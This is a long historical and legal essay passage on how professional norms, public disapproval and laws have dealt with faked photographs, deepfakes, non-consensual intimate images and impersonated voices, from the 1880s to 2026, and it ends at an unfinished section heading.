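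Scientific journals have also tried to stop faked images through their own rules. Biologists publish photographs of cells and of protein bands on gels, and an author who copies a band or hides an inconvenient one is faking a result. In 2002 the *Journal of Cell Biology* began to inspect the images in every accepted paper. In the first few years, roughly a quarter of the papers had at least one figure that the authors had to remake because it broke the journal's rules. In about 1 percent, the manipulation affected the findings, so the editors withdrew their acceptance. In 2016 the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues reported on 20,621 published papers whose images Bik had examined by eye for duplication. They found problems in 3.8 percent and signs of deliberate manipulation in at least half of those.

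The journal counted any breach of its rules before publication, while Bik looked only for duplicated images in published papers. Both studies concern people who sign their work, share strong views about fraud and can lose their careers over it. Under those conditions, the norm kept outright fabrication rare, at perhaps one or two papers in a hundred, but many authors didn't know or didn't follow the finer rules until somebody inspected their figures.

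### Generated pictures reach the newsroom

In 2023, World Press Photo announced that it would permit generative AI in its Open Format category as long as real photographs remained the central part of the work. Photographers objected, and the foundation reversed itself within days, as DIYPhotography's *World Press Photo Contest updates rules to exclude AI-generated imagery* reports. The current rules, in World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, even ban AI tools that enlarge and sharpen a picture, because they add information that the camera never recorded. The foundation changed course without a law or even a dismissal. The contest depends on entries, and the photographers who objected could have stayed away.

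Newsrooms have had more trouble with pictures that come from outside. In late February and March 2026, during the war between Iran and the US–Israeli coalition, German media published a series of images from an Iranian agency called SalamPix. According to Deutsche Welle, the French agency Abaca Press had passed them on to the databases of three established suppliers, dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. *Der Spiegel* asked the forensics company Neuramancer to examine five suspicious pictures, three of which it classified as likely AI-generated, including an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* lists nine other outlets that *Der Spiegel* named as affected, including Deutsche Welle itself.

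Kaptur's *A Question of Trust* explains how the pictures got so far. The first agency vouches for the photographer, a second agency vouches for the first, and the newspaper vouches for the second. Each is supposed to check, but each has a reason to assume that the one before it already has. Once the professionals knew, they acted quickly. The Dutch agency ANP alerted the broadcaster RTL, which took its pictures down and published an explanation of which ones and why. *Der Spiegel* removed everything from SalamPix, and the three German suppliers blocked the agency. But this exclusion by gatekeepers came after publication, and it may matter little to whoever made the pictures if their aim was to get them into the German press once.

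Some breaches are closer to what Horgan described in 1884. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes a picture of a Kuwaiti man confronting a kneeling American pilot who had parachuted from his jet. The event was real, but somebody had used AI to "enhance" the picture, and media outlets published it. An editor who checks only whether the event happened would not catch such a picture.

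Criticism can still change the behavior of a publisher that has been breaking the rule openly. Upday, a news portal owned by the German publisher Axel Springer, automatically rewrites other outlets' stories and used to illustrate many of them with AI pictures, some of them misleading. Upday kept the automated articles, but in August 2026, after the media magazine *Übermedien* asked about the pictures, a spokesman announced that it would use no more of them and that staff were removing the old ones (Kräher, *Visuelle Fake-News*, 2026).

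Photographers may now break the rule without knowing it. In November 2026 the *New York Times* told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027, the latest version of Adobe's editing program. Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) reports the paper's warning that the program's AI features work in ways users may not notice and can label a photograph's file as AI-generated. *《紐約時報》禁特約攝影師使用Photoshop 2027，憂新聞照片遭標記為AI生成* (2026), from Taiwan's 自由時報, also describes a concern that photographers could use generative AI unknowingly. The *Times* can impose the ban on freelancers who want more work from it.

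### Why more fakes need not mean collapse

Habgood-Coote builds his philosophical argument on this history. He is answering Regina Rini's account of the threat in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), which starts from the difference between being told something and seeing it. If a friend says that a minister shouted at a waiter, you depend on your friend's honesty. If you watch a video of it, you seem to depend on nobody, since the camera records what is in front of it whatever the person holding it believes. Recordings can therefore act as a backstop for testimony, because people can check what someone said against them and speak more carefully knowing that a recording may exist.

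Rini thinks deepfakes stop video from being an independent check on what people say. Once viewers know that a video might be fabricated, they have to trust whoever made it or judge how likely it is to be fake. She thinks this would change the kind of knowledge video gives, and that it could happen even if fakes stayed fairly rare, because viewers only need to know that a video could be fake.

Habgood-Coote replies that viewers always depended on other people. One premise is Dominic Lopes's point about punishment, which Lopes uses to explain why trust survived when digital cameras replaced film in newsrooms and forensic laboratories. The other premise comes from Sanford Goldberg's work on instruments. When you read a thermometer, you rely on no particular person, but you do rely on people to design, calibrate and maintain thermometers properly. Goldberg calls this diffuse reliance. Your belief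 about the temperature is justified if those people follow suitable rules, and otherwise unjustified even when it is true.

Cameras are instruments, so a belief based on a video is only as reliable as the practice of making and sharing videos. Habgood-Coote therefore treats deepfakes as more violations of rules that people were already breaking. Anyone who argues that this amount of rule-breaking will destroy the practice has to explain why it survived the rule-breaking of the nineteenth century. Habgood-Coote cites two earlier predictions that did not come true. In 1869 a writer in the *New York World* asked who could ever trust a photograph again, and in 1985 a magazine cover carried the line "the end of photography as evidence of anything."

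Habgood-Coote acknowledges that Goldberg doesn't explain how justified a belief is when people follow the rules only some of the time, which leaves a gap in the argument. Habgood-Coote thinks the reasonable view is that beliefs keep some important justification as long as the rule-breaking isn't catastrophic, but he doesn't settle how much rule-breaking would be catastrophic.

Don Fallis's *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) treats the damage as a loss of information, which is a matter of degree. To use invented numbers, suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a minister took a bribe, and then a video of it appears. If such a video would appear half the time when the minister is guilty and once in a thousand times when he is innocent, you should now be about 98 percent sure. If one innocent minister in twenty is faked in this way, the same video should leave you only about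 53 percent sure. Habgood-Coote is right that this is a change of degree, but that might not reassure a court or a voter.

The history is also a weaker test of Rini's fear than it seems, because readers had little trust in news photographs to lose. In a short version of his argument for Cardiff University, he calls the illustrated newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s perhaps the best historical model for a world full of deepfakes, and points out that readers' trust in photography didn't collapse. But Tucher finds that photographs were nearly invisible in the mass daily press in those decades. Many readers preferred drawings, and buyers of photographs had no special reason to expect a picture of a current event to be more truthful than a portrait with the wrinkles removed. The period shows that a trade can create trust where there was little, which is encouraging, but keeping trust during a flood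 of fakes is a different achievement. The switch to digital cameras that Lopes describes is the better precedent, because by then people did trust news photographs.

Some evidence suggests that doubt is spreading to genuine pictures. When Israel struck Tehran in June 2025, the fact-checkers at Factnameh expected the usual old footage with new captions. Instead, they write in EDMO's *The First AI War*, they saw many genuine pictures by residents that other people called fake. Some claimed that one picture, of a corpse in the rubble, came from Syria. That lie needed no AI, since it only misstated where the picture was taken. But Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that generative AI now lets every side in a war replace documented reality with "permanent doubt."

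Habgood-Coote partly answers this by suggesting that people can check sources against one another, so video can be useful without standing outside the system. The fact-checkers did this when they placed the body in Tehran. But such checking takes time and skill, and a resident with a phone has no agency to vouch for her. Lopes's point about punishment applies to professionals, so it gives her pictures very little protection.

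### Whom the rule binds and whom it protects

The press norm worked on people whom an editor could name and stop paying. World Press Photo still relies on identifying people, and its entrants have to prove that they are professionals, with a press card for instance, according to PhMuseum's *2026 World Press Photo Contest*. When the name is false, the sanction doesn't reach the person behind it. Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026) lists outlets that have published articles by authors who didn't exist. *Wired* caught one in 2025, and the *Mississippi Free Press* caught another in 2026, but only after receiving an invoice in a name that didn't match. These cases involve text, but someone could invent a photographer in the same way. Newspapers have also been replacing staff photographers with members of the public, over whom editors have much less control.

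When a rule leads readers to trust a certain look, forgers can copy that look. According to Columbia News, Tucher argues in a later book that once journalists had established the outward signs of factual reporting, propagandists could use those signs to present falsehoods. A deepfake made to look like a news bulletin uses them in the same way.

The rule against faking was also made to protect readers from being shown something that didn't happen, and it does much less to limit what a photographer may do to the person in front of the camera. In 1900 a trade annual praised news photographers for giving "no quarter even to people who do not wish to be photographed". Accuracy was uneven too. Until the 1980s manufacturers and laboratories calibrated colour film to white skin, so a photographer who followed every rule could still leave a Black person's face in shadow. Habgood-Coote counts this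 as a failure of the practice's norms even in its supposed golden age. A sexual deepfake of a woman, if labelled as AI, doesn't break the press photographers' main rule, because it doesn't deceive the viewer.

The change was also slow, though how slow depends on the starting date. Reporters took little more than ten years to turn "fake" from a cheerful word into an insult. Photographers took longer, from Horgan's remark in 1884 to the first decade of the twentieth century, and if Stepno is right, the public's trust in news photographs only settled in the 1930s. The word "deepfake" is nine years old and already sounds bad to most people. But reporters and photographers had a reason to police each other, because condemning fakes helped them build a profession, and the people who make sexual deepfakes have no comparable reason.

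Besides disapproval and community policing, Habgood-Coote suggests cutting off the money in deepfake pornography, banning deepfake forums from mainstream sites and taking down free deepfake software. He thinks this might be cheaper and more effective than building detectors. These measures depend on companies being willing to act, much as the press norm depended on editors. They would also help the people depicted, which the newspaper rule was never meant to do.

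## Private people in unauthorised and faked photographs

The newspaper rule against faking protected readers but did little for a woman whose picture appeared somewhere without her permission. Before 1888 that seldom happened to private people, because nearly every photograph of a person was one they had gone to a studio and paid for. The legal historian Jessica Lake reports in *Kodak Camera* (2019) that by 1850 Americans were spending between eight and twelve million dollars a year on portraits, which made up 95 percent of all photographs.

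### The Kodak and its fiends

In 1888 George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a small camera loaded with a roll of film. Owners posted the camera to the factory, which sent back prints and a fresh roll. By 1905 the company had sold 1.2 million cameras, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*. Taking a photograph no longer required skill, much as faking one no longer does today. However, a Kodak owner still had to stand near the person he photographed.

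Critics called the new amateur photographers "Kodak fiends." In 1890 the *Hawaiian Gazette* described them as "merciless and omnipresent," in a clipping that Lauren Weinstein shared with a privacy mailing list in *The Kodak Fiend*. In 1900 a writer in the *Ladies' Home Journal*, quoted by Lake, complained that the etiquette of the "kodaker" had not kept pace with the camera. *A Teen Girl's Stolen Photo Sparked America's First Battle Over Image Rights* (Gandhi, 2026) recounts that the same magazine warned women to be careful about who held their negatives, which was sensible advice but left the precautions to the women.

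Enforcement of the new etiquette was uneven. Theodore Roosevelt showed his irritation when people tried to "Kodak" him, and the *New York Times* reported that Reginald Vanderbilt had horsewhipped a man he accused of photographing him, but few people were rich enough to risk doing the same. Newspapers were the most likely gatekeepers, yet those that printed warnings about the "deadly little boxes" also encouraged people to break the rule by paying twice as much for candid pictures of famous people as for studio portraits.

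Faked nudes were on sale by 1888, when, according to Smithsonian magazine, the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock arrested an amateur photographer for selling pictures that put "the heads of innocent women on the undraped bodies of other females." These were sexual deepfakes made without software. Comstock needed no new statute to act, but his cause was indecency, and he would presumably also have arrested a man who sold nudes of a willing model. The law he enforced only incidentally protected the women whose heads were used. Arrests did not end the trade. Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos* lists an 1891 report from Chicago of a gang selling fake nudes of society women, and a gang in 1905 that used "indecent trick photographs" for blackmail.

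Some Americans already thought that the women themselves needed a law. *Privacy, property or propriety* (Lake, 2014) describes several attempts to stop people circulating women's portraits without permission, including a federal "Bill to Protect Ladies" in 1888, which Congress did not pass. Lake counts the most famous legal article on privacy, *The Right to Privacy* (1890), among these attempts. In it, the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote that people had felt for years that the law "must afford some remedy" to private people whose portraits strangers passed around. So the norm had plenty of support by 1890, at least among those who published on the subject.

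### A face on a flour bag

Advertisers broke the norm anyway, partly because they wanted photographs of respectable women, and another norm kept most of those women from appearing in adverts. Commercial modelling and stock photographs did not exist yet, so advertisers bought portraits from studio photographers without asking the sitters. Elizabeth Peck, a teetotal widow in Iowa, sat for a portrait in 1904. Newspapers across the country then printed it in adverts for Duffy's Pure Malt Whiskey, above a statement that she was a nurse who gave the whiskey to her patients.

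Peck could sue for libel because the advert made false claims about her that hurt her reputation. When her case against a Chicago newspaper reached the US Supreme Court in 1909, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that many people see no harm in whiskey. He thought it was enough that an important and respectable part of the community would think less of her, since liability was "not a question of a majority vote." Libel law therefore depended on community opinion, and it did not help people whose pictures advertisers used without making them look bad.

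Abigail Roberson, a 17-year-old orphan in Rochester, New York, had her portrait taken for her own use and later saw it on a neighbour's bag of flour. According to the New York Court of Appeals' opinion in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902), the Franklin Mills Company had circulated about 25,000 prints of her face under the words "Flour of the Family," and they hung in shops, warehouses and saloons. She sued for $15,000 and an order to stop the use of her picture. Her complaint said that people who recognised her scoffed and jeered at her until she fell ill, so social disapproval fell on her rather than on the company.

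She won in the lower courts and lost in the Court of Appeals, by four votes to three. Chief Judge Alton Parker found no precedent for a right of privacy before Warren and Brandeis argued for one. He also thought courts could not limit such a right once they had created it. If a person could stop others from printing her picture, he reasoned, she could presumably stop them from printing remarks about her looks or habits, and then from speaking them aloud. Libel did not help her either, because the likeness was good and there was nothing harmful about advertising flour, though Parker allowed that a picture in an advert for certain medicines might be libellous. He added that other women would have appreciated the compliment. He also wrote that the legislature could forbid people to use someone's picture for advertising without consent.

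The decision infuriated the public. One magazine proposed a line of "Chief Justice" cigars with Parker's face on the box, and Denis O'Brien, a judge in the majority, took the unusual step of defending the ruling in a law review. At its next session the legislature passed more or less the law Parker had suggested. The 1903 act, quoted in *Binns v. Vitagraph Co. of America* (1913), made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or picture "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade" without written consent. The person could also sue for damages and a court order stopping the use.

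Here the norm clearly came before the statute, which penalised conduct that already outraged people. But their outrage had not persuaded Franklin Mills to take the posters down, and Roberson alleged in her lawsuit that the company was still printing them.

The act could apply to fakes as well as photographs. The Vitagraph company made a film in which an actor played Jack Binns, a ship's wireless operator famous for calling rescuers to a sinking liner. In 1913 the Court of Appeals held that the actor's portrayal was Binns's "picture," since the word covered any representation of a living person. Legislators have since added likeness and voice to the part of the law that lets people sue, as the New York State Senate's current text of *Action for injunction and for damages* shows.

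The act's limit to advertising and trade has lasted much longer. The act did not cover a man who faked a nude of his neighbour and passed it round a bar for free, because he was not advertising or selling anything. New York's courts never reversed Roberson, so no broader protection took the act's place. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, the state still has no general right of privacy outside its statutes.

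Georgia's judges went further without waiting for a legislature. An insurance company put a photograph of Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, in a newspaper next to one of a sickly, badly dressed man who had supposedly failed to buy a policy. The caption quoted Pavesich praising his own policies, though he had none. Many fake endorsements today also combine a real photograph with invented words. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously rejected the New York ruling. It held that using someone's picture in an advert without consent violated a right of privacy, and that Pavesich could recover money without proving a particular loss.

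Justice Andrew Cobb based the right on feelings he thought everyone shared. He wrote that any person of normal intellect recognises that some matters are private and instinctively resents intrusion into them. The judges thought they were giving people a way to enforce an existing standard, which is close to the idea of legal backing. Cobb also held that free speech limited the right and that a candidate for office gave up part of it. Most American states later followed Georgia.

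Smithsonian magazine complains that the law came to concern profiting from someone's likeness more than the exploitation itself. That seems fair for New York. Georgia's reasoning was much broader, but the case still concerned an advert. Roberson knew whom to sue because an advert, unlike most misuse, has to name the company selling the flour.

### Fake pictures with the President

Around 1911, visitors to Washington could buy a picture of themselves shaking hands with President William Howard Taft, whom they had not met. The photographer posed the customer and printed their image beside a stock image of Taft with his hand out. Bridal couples were especially keen, according to *Faked Photographs* (1912), a report from Washington reprinted in the New Zealand newspaper the *Dominion*. Customers knew the picture was fake, but some of their friends at home probably thought it was real.

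A federal prosecutor told the trade to stop. One photographer appealed to the White House, which backed the prosecutor, and the sales ended for a while. No law forbade the pictures. The *Dominion* report supposed that the photographer would give in because the Supreme Court had lately ruled that a person's photograph was his or her own property. The court had ruled no such thing, and the story may be a garbled version of Peck's libel case. But if the photographer believed something similar, he gave in to a law that did not exist. Even if he didn't, a prosecutor's warning is much more frightening than a neighbour's disapproval. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what disapproval can do alone, especially since the public seems to have liked the pictures.

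In 1912, officials found one of the Taft fakes on a fugitive wanted for human trafficking, who had reportedly used it to win his victims' trust. The Justice Department drafted a bill, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced it on July 29. Lodge had reportedly come across a photograph of himself with a man he had never met. The bill would have made it a crime to produce, sell or display a "fraudulent or untrue photograph" of a person, or a picture that passed for a photograph, without that person's permission. The penalty would have been up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000, about $31,800 in today's money.

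A Pennsylvania newspaper, the *Intelligencer Journal*, supported Lodge's bill and wanted state laws as well against what it called "photographic crimes." The magazine *American Photography* called the bill "indefensible," because photographers and publishers would be "continually liable to blackmailing suits." The objection had merit, since the bill depended on whether a sitter had consented, and a sitter who had agreed in the studio could later deny it. New York had dealt with the same problem in 1903 by requiring written consent, which also gave honest photographers proof.

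The bill also covered much that nobody minded. PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* (2025) describes three composite pictures of that year's presidential candidates, which the *New-York Tribune* printed six weeks after Lodge introduced the bill. They showed Taft on an elephant, Woodrow Wilson on a donkey and Roosevelt on a moose. As worded, the bill would have made the editors criminals unless all three men had agreed. It was also unlikely to deter a trafficker, who already risked prison for a far worse crime.

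Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old panics about new technology, found no sign that the Senate ever voted on the bill. On March 7, 1913, three days after Wilson took office, a Pennsylvania newspaper reported that fake photographs of him were in Washington too, so people had respected Taft's objection only until about the time he left office.

Pessimists Archive's explanation is that the drafters targeted speculative harms and left out the proven ones. Nobody seems to have defended the bill by citing the women in Chicago or the blackmail gang of 1905. A narrower law against faked nudes might have passed, though that is a guess. Presidents and senators annoyed by a fake could have the government's lawyers write a bill, but the women in the nudes had no such help.

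### How people got used to snapshots

When Judge Parker ran for president in 1904, photographers followed him. He told the Associated Press that he reserved the right to put his hands in his pockets without being "everlastingly afraid" of being photographed. Roberson replied in an open letter in the *New York Times* that he had no such right, as his own court had ruled in her case. She was correct, and Americans in public places still have no general right against being photographed.

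The panic over amateur photographers still faded. "Somehow we survived the rise of the 'Kodak fiend,'" Weinstein wrote, expecting that we would survive photography on the internet too. This history is the strongest part of the case for relying on custom, because American legislators mostly left ordinary snapshots alone and people worked out tolerable manners for them.

They could do so partly because the photographers and the photographed were largely the same people. If Smithsonian magazine's figure is right, Eastman's company had persuaded nearly a third of Americans to take up photography by 1905. A man who photographed his friends at the beach would appear in their albums too, which gave him a reason to leave out the picture of someone falling over. This corresponds to a version of Bicchieri's game in which both players have a camera. The harm was also usually small, because a snapshot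 showed something the person had really done in front of other people.

But custom settled the matter partly by lowering people's expectations. Some Victorians thought it an outrage for a stranger to hold their likeness, but their grandchildren minded less. *You as a Brand* (Lidsky, 2016), a review of Samantha Barbas's history of image law, highlights the book's central observation that people want both to expose themselves to the public and to manage the image they present. Once people enjoyed being seen, complaining about being photographed at all began to sound odd. When complaints stop, photographers may be behaving better or their subjects may have given up, and the record doesn't show which. The difference hardly matters for most snapshots, since someone who no longer minds has lost little, but it would matter a lot if people came to accept faked nudes in the same way.

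Germany regulated snapshots by law instead of leaving them to custom. In 1898 two photographers got into the room where Otto von Bismarck, the former German chancellor, had just died, and photographed his body. The scandal helped to produce a 1907 law that forbids publishing or displaying someone's portrait without consent, with exceptions for news and for people who merely happen to be in the view. Germans went on taking photographs, so a general rule about publication was evidently workable. It is harder to know whether Germans treated one another better than Americans did.

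### Intimate pictures and who bore the shame

Someone else usually had to develop film, and the awkwardness of this was a safeguard against taking intimate pictures. Digital cameras and phones removed the need for a developer, and in the 2000s many couples began to take and send such pictures. Some people published them after a break-up, and the press called this "revenge porn," though revenge was often not the motive. From 2010 to 2012 Hunter Moore ran a site called Is Anyone Up?, where users sent in nudes of people they knew and Moore posted them beside the person's name and social media profile. He enjoyed the notoriety. When he went to prison, it was for hacking and identity theft, because he had paid a man to break into people's email accounts for more pictures.

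Few people would have said in public that Moore's visitors were behaving well. But it was hard to direct disapproval at the man who had sent in a picture, because he could stay anonymous, while the post showed the woman's face and often her name. Onlookers also knew an old rule about how modest women behave, and no equally familiar rule about what a man may do with a picture a woman has given him. So they asked why she had taken it. In Rochester people had jeered at Roberson for a portrait in which she was fully dressed, and by the same rule these pictures were much worse.

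Citron and Franks cite a survey of 1,244 people in which more than half of the victims said that their full name and a link to their social media profile had appeared with the picture, and over 20 percent said the same of their email address and phone number. They also cite a 2009 study for Microsoft in which nearly 80 percent of employers looked up job applicants online, and rejected them about 70 percent of the time because of what they found. An employer might bear the woman no ill will and simply prefer a candidate who causes no awkwardness, but the rejection still works as a sanction that she has done nothing to deserve.

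In 2014 a New York judge dismissed charges against Ian Barber, who had allegedly posted nude pictures of his girlfriend on Twitter and sent them to her sister and her employer. The judge called the conduct "reprehensible" but found that it fitted none of the offences the prosecutors had chosen. As in Roberson more than a century earlier, a New York court disapproved of what had happened but found no rule against it. The 1903 act didn't help the woman either, because Barber wasn't selling anything.

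Citron and Franks reviewed the usual alternatives. A woman could sue, but she might have to use her own name, which drew more attention to the pictures, and the man often had no money to pay her. Copyright helped only if she had taken the picture herself. Harassment laws generally required repeated conduct, though a single upload could ruin someone. Under Section 230, a federal law of 1996, she could seldom hold the site responsible for what its users posted.

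Citron and Franks replied to people who ask why a woman took an intimate picture that consent applies only in the context in which it was given. A patient who undresses for a doctor has not agreed to let him hang a photograph of her in the waiting room, and most people see this. Citron and Franks thought that people fail to see it with intimate pictures because they have long played down harms that fall mainly on women. They compared this with domestic violence and sexual harassment at work, which many people regarded as private misfortunes until the law began to treat them as wrongs. So they wanted to make it a crime to knowingly disclose someone's sexually explicit image without consent, with exceptions for matters of public interest, and without requiring prosecutors to prove that the offender meant to cause distress.

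Critics worried more about the remedy than the aim. Sarah Jeong argued in *Wired* in 2013 that a new crime risked sweeping in protected speech, and that victims already had some tools, including copyright. Arizona's 2014 law was so loosely drafted that booksellers sued, fearing prosecution over art books and news photographs, and the state agreed not to enforce it until legislators had rewritten it. *American Photography* had made the same objection to the Lodge bill. The objection was correct in Arizona, but it applied to the law's original wording, which legislators fixed.

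New Jersey made such disclosure a crime in 2004, and for almost a decade hardly any state followed. California did in 2013, but at first its law covered only pictures that the offender had taken, so it did not protect a woman who had photographed herself. A year later California removed this exclusion, which had made the onlookers' question part of the law. By the end of 2019 more than forty states, including New York, had a law, and in May 2025 South Carolina became the last state to pass one. New York added a law in 2020 on sexually explicit depictions, which covers digital fakes, as Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York* notes.

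Some of the new laws still reflected the old suspicion of the woman pictured. In 2018 Vermont's Supreme Court upheld the state's law in a case where one woman had got into a man's Facebook account and published nudes that another woman had sent him. The next year the court threw out the charge because the woman pictured had not been in a relationship with the man, and prosecutors had not shown that she could reasonably expect him to keep the pictures private.

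The dates do not clearly show that the law worked where shame had failed. In 2015 Reddit, Twitter and Google all announced that they would, on request, remove intimate images posted without consent or search results for them, though no American statute required it. They acted a few months after hackers had published private pictures of famous actresses, while one state after another was passing a law, so public anger, legislation and the companies' own interests all favoured removal. Any of these might have reduced the sharing, and nobody had been measuring it consistently from before the laws.

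A 2017 survey is about the best evidence available. Asia Eaton, Holly Jacobs and Yanet Ruvalcaba questioned 3,044 American adults on Facebook for the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a campaign group that Jacobs had founded after an ex-boyfriend posted pictures of her. About one in eight said someone had shared a sexual image of them without consent or threatened to, and about one in twenty admitted to having shared one of someone else. More than thirty states had laws against such sharing by then, but the survey asked about people's whole lives, so it can't show whether the laws made any difference.

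Its most interesting result is that 79 percent of those who admitted sharing an image said they had not meant to hurt the person. People tend to give the mildest account of what they confess to, so the true figure is probably lower. But if even half of them were honest, a good deal of this misuse came from people who thought of the picture as gossip or something to show their friends, and who were not weighing revenge against a prison sentence. A friend asking "why are you showing me this?" might have stopped some of them, and so might simply knowing that it was a crime.

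## Impersonated voices, from radio to cloned calls

Faking someone's face requires a picture, but a good mimic can imitate a voice after hearing it a few times. Americans have been arguing about imitated voices since the early days of network radio. Over ninety years, the people the rules had to restrain have changed from the makers of one radio programme to advertising agencies, then to anyone who could fake a phone number, and now to anyone with a voice-cloning account and a short recording.

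### The President's voice on the radio

The radio program *The March of Time* began in 1931 to promote Time magazine. Portable recording barely existed, so actors performed the week's news live in a New York studio, copying voices they had studied in newsreels. *The March of Time Radio Docudrama* (Meyers, 2018) draws on the private archive of BBDO, the advertising agency that produced the program. In 1933 a listener found the re-enactment of an attempt on Franklin Roosevelt's life so realistic that she wondered whether someone had recorded the event with a "sound machine." Many people mistook a 1937 scene for the pilot Amelia Earhart's real last transmission.

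One of Time's managers had worried about impersonating living people in what sounded like a serious news programme. According to OTRR's *The March Of Time*, a summary of John Dunning's history of radio, his partner replied that the actors would speak only words the newsmakers had really said. But when a torpedo sank a British ship in 1938 and killed everyone aboard, the writers invented a scene in which the captain calls out for his wife, Laura. Time held that "A voice, as a face, is public domain." BBDO held that a news programme, unlike an advertisement, needed no permission from the people it imitated.

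In 1934 Eleanor Roosevelt visited BBDO and listened to William Adams, the actor who played her husband. She thought he was wonderful but believed she could tell the difference. By the end of the year the President had asked the agency to stop. He relied on his Fireside Chats to speak directly to the public, and he feared that listeners would confuse the programme's scripted remarks with his own. He let the programme imitate him again in 1936 and complained again in 1937. Smithsonian magazine's *The Infamous “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast Was a Magnificent Fluke* reports that by 1938 the major networks forbade most programmes to impersonate the president. The practice may not have ended for good, since a 1943 magazine tally cited by OTRR still lists Roosevelt as the show's third most imitated figure.

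No statute backed Roosevelt's request. New York's 1903 act covered names and pictures but not voices, and the advertising agency he had asked held no broadcasting licence, though the stations that carried its programme did. Time's *Radio*, an article from about 1938, describes running a station as a government-granted privilege that owners had to ask to renew every six months. Reason's *FDR's War Against the Press* says that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) cut the period from three years when it began work in 1934, while the American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946) gives six months as the original term. Either way, owners had to apply to the regulator twice a year, and the commission's secretary had run radio for Roosevelt's 1932 campaign.

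Broadcasters also followed the administration's hints on much larger matters than impersonation. Econlib (2017) recounts that a CBS vice-president promised the network would carry nothing critical of any administration policy. A company that anxious hardly needed a threat, and Meyers describes none over the impersonations. Only a few companies had to agree, because programmes with a national audience generally went out through CBS or NBC, even though there were hundreds of stations and only 30 percent of them belonged to a network in 1935.

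Roosevelt's position mattered as much as the licences did. Others who objected to the programme got much less. Germany banned it, and anger among German-American listeners helped drive away one sponsor, the chewing-gum company Wrigley, after six months. The programme continued, and Hitler was its most imitated figure in 1938. An actor also played Bruno Hauptmann, the man convicted of killing the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby, for almost two years, up to a re-enactment of his execution. The networks' rule against imitating the president gave nobody else any control over their own voice.

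Even that rule was easy to get round. For his *War of the Worlds* broadcast in October 1938, Orson Welles chose an actor who could imitate Roosevelt's voice perfectly to play a fictional Secretary of the Interior, and hinted that the actor should sound presidential.

The White House still objected to imitations of the President's voice a generation later. In December 1962 a Washington station, WWDC, ran announcements by Vaughn Meader, a comedian famous for imitating John F. Kennedy. Meader gave his own name at the start, so he probably deceived few listeners. The FCC's chairman denounced the announcements without having heard them, and Kennedy's press secretary telephoned the station's president. According to Broadcasting Telecasting (1962), the station's president said he had already cancelled them because he had heard one on his car radio and had doubts.

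He may have thought the joke was in poor taste, or he may have been thinking of his licence. Meader's comedy album was selling at a record rate at the time, and a record company needs no licence. The comparison suggests that licensing may have mattered, but it is imperfect because the announcements also made it sound as if the President was recommending a radio station. The broadcasters' own code forbade such endorsements if they misled people.

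### Singers who had said no

Advertising agencies did not keep to the principle that BBDO had accepted in 1931. In 1985 Young & Rubicam, which had produced *The March of Time* in the 1940s, made nineteen television commercials for Ford around hit songs of the 1970s. It tried to hire the original singers first and used sound-alikes in the ten cases where it couldn't get them.

Bette Midler's agent turned the agency down as soon as he heard it wanted her for a commercial. The agency hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's recording of "Do You Want to Dance." The agency had paid for the right to use the song, so copyright did not protect Midler. The trial judge compared the agency's behaviour to that of an "average thief" but found no law against it.

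In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) a federal appeals court reversed that decision. It held that a seller who deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product commits a wrong under California law. Judge John Noonan wrote, "A voice is as distinctive and personal as a face," in effect drawing the opposite conclusion from Time's comparison half a century before. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency.

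Earlier rulings on imitated voices had conflicted. In 1962 a court let the actor Bert Lahr, the Cowardly Lion of *The Wizard of Oz*, pursue a claim over a cleaning-fluid commercial in which a cartoon duck imitated his voice. But in 1970 Nancy Sinatra lost a similar case over a tyre advert, also made by Young & Rubicam. Until 1988, an agency had some reason to think imitation was lawful, and performers' objections had not stopped the practice.

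Tom Waits's case is better evidence of what the law added, because his imitators knew the legal risk. Waits had said publicly that he would never do commercials. In 1988 the agency Tracy-Locke wanted a radio advert for Doritos in the style of his song "Step Right Up," which mocks salesmen, and found a Dallas musician who had performed Waits's songs for years. The Midler ruling was a few months old, and a lawyer warned the agency that it could be sued. One of its executives had the singer record a second version without the imitation and told the client, Frito-Lay, about the risk. Frito-Lay chose the imitation anyway, and the agency promised to cover any legal costs. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) the appeals court upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages.

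One ruling therefore did not deter a large company that understood it, though the second award was presumably harder to ignore. Like Roberson, both singers knew whom to sue. But the *Midler* rule protects only well-known voices, so it would not help a teacher whose pupils clone her voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, covers anyone's voice, including simulations of it.

Public anger and legal risk again coincided in May 2024, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Scarlett Johansson said that she had refused to lend the product her voice and that one of its voices, Sky, sounded eerily like her. OpenAI replied that another actress had recorded Sky in her natural voice, but withdrew Sky within days. Johansson's lawyers had already written to the company, so it is hard to say how much public disapproval contributed to the withdrawal.

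Less famous performers have had to go to court. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the voice-cloning company Lovo, saying its service offered their voices under invented names. In 2025 a federal judge let them proceed under New York's 1903 act, which legislators had since extended to cover voices.

### Calls with a false number

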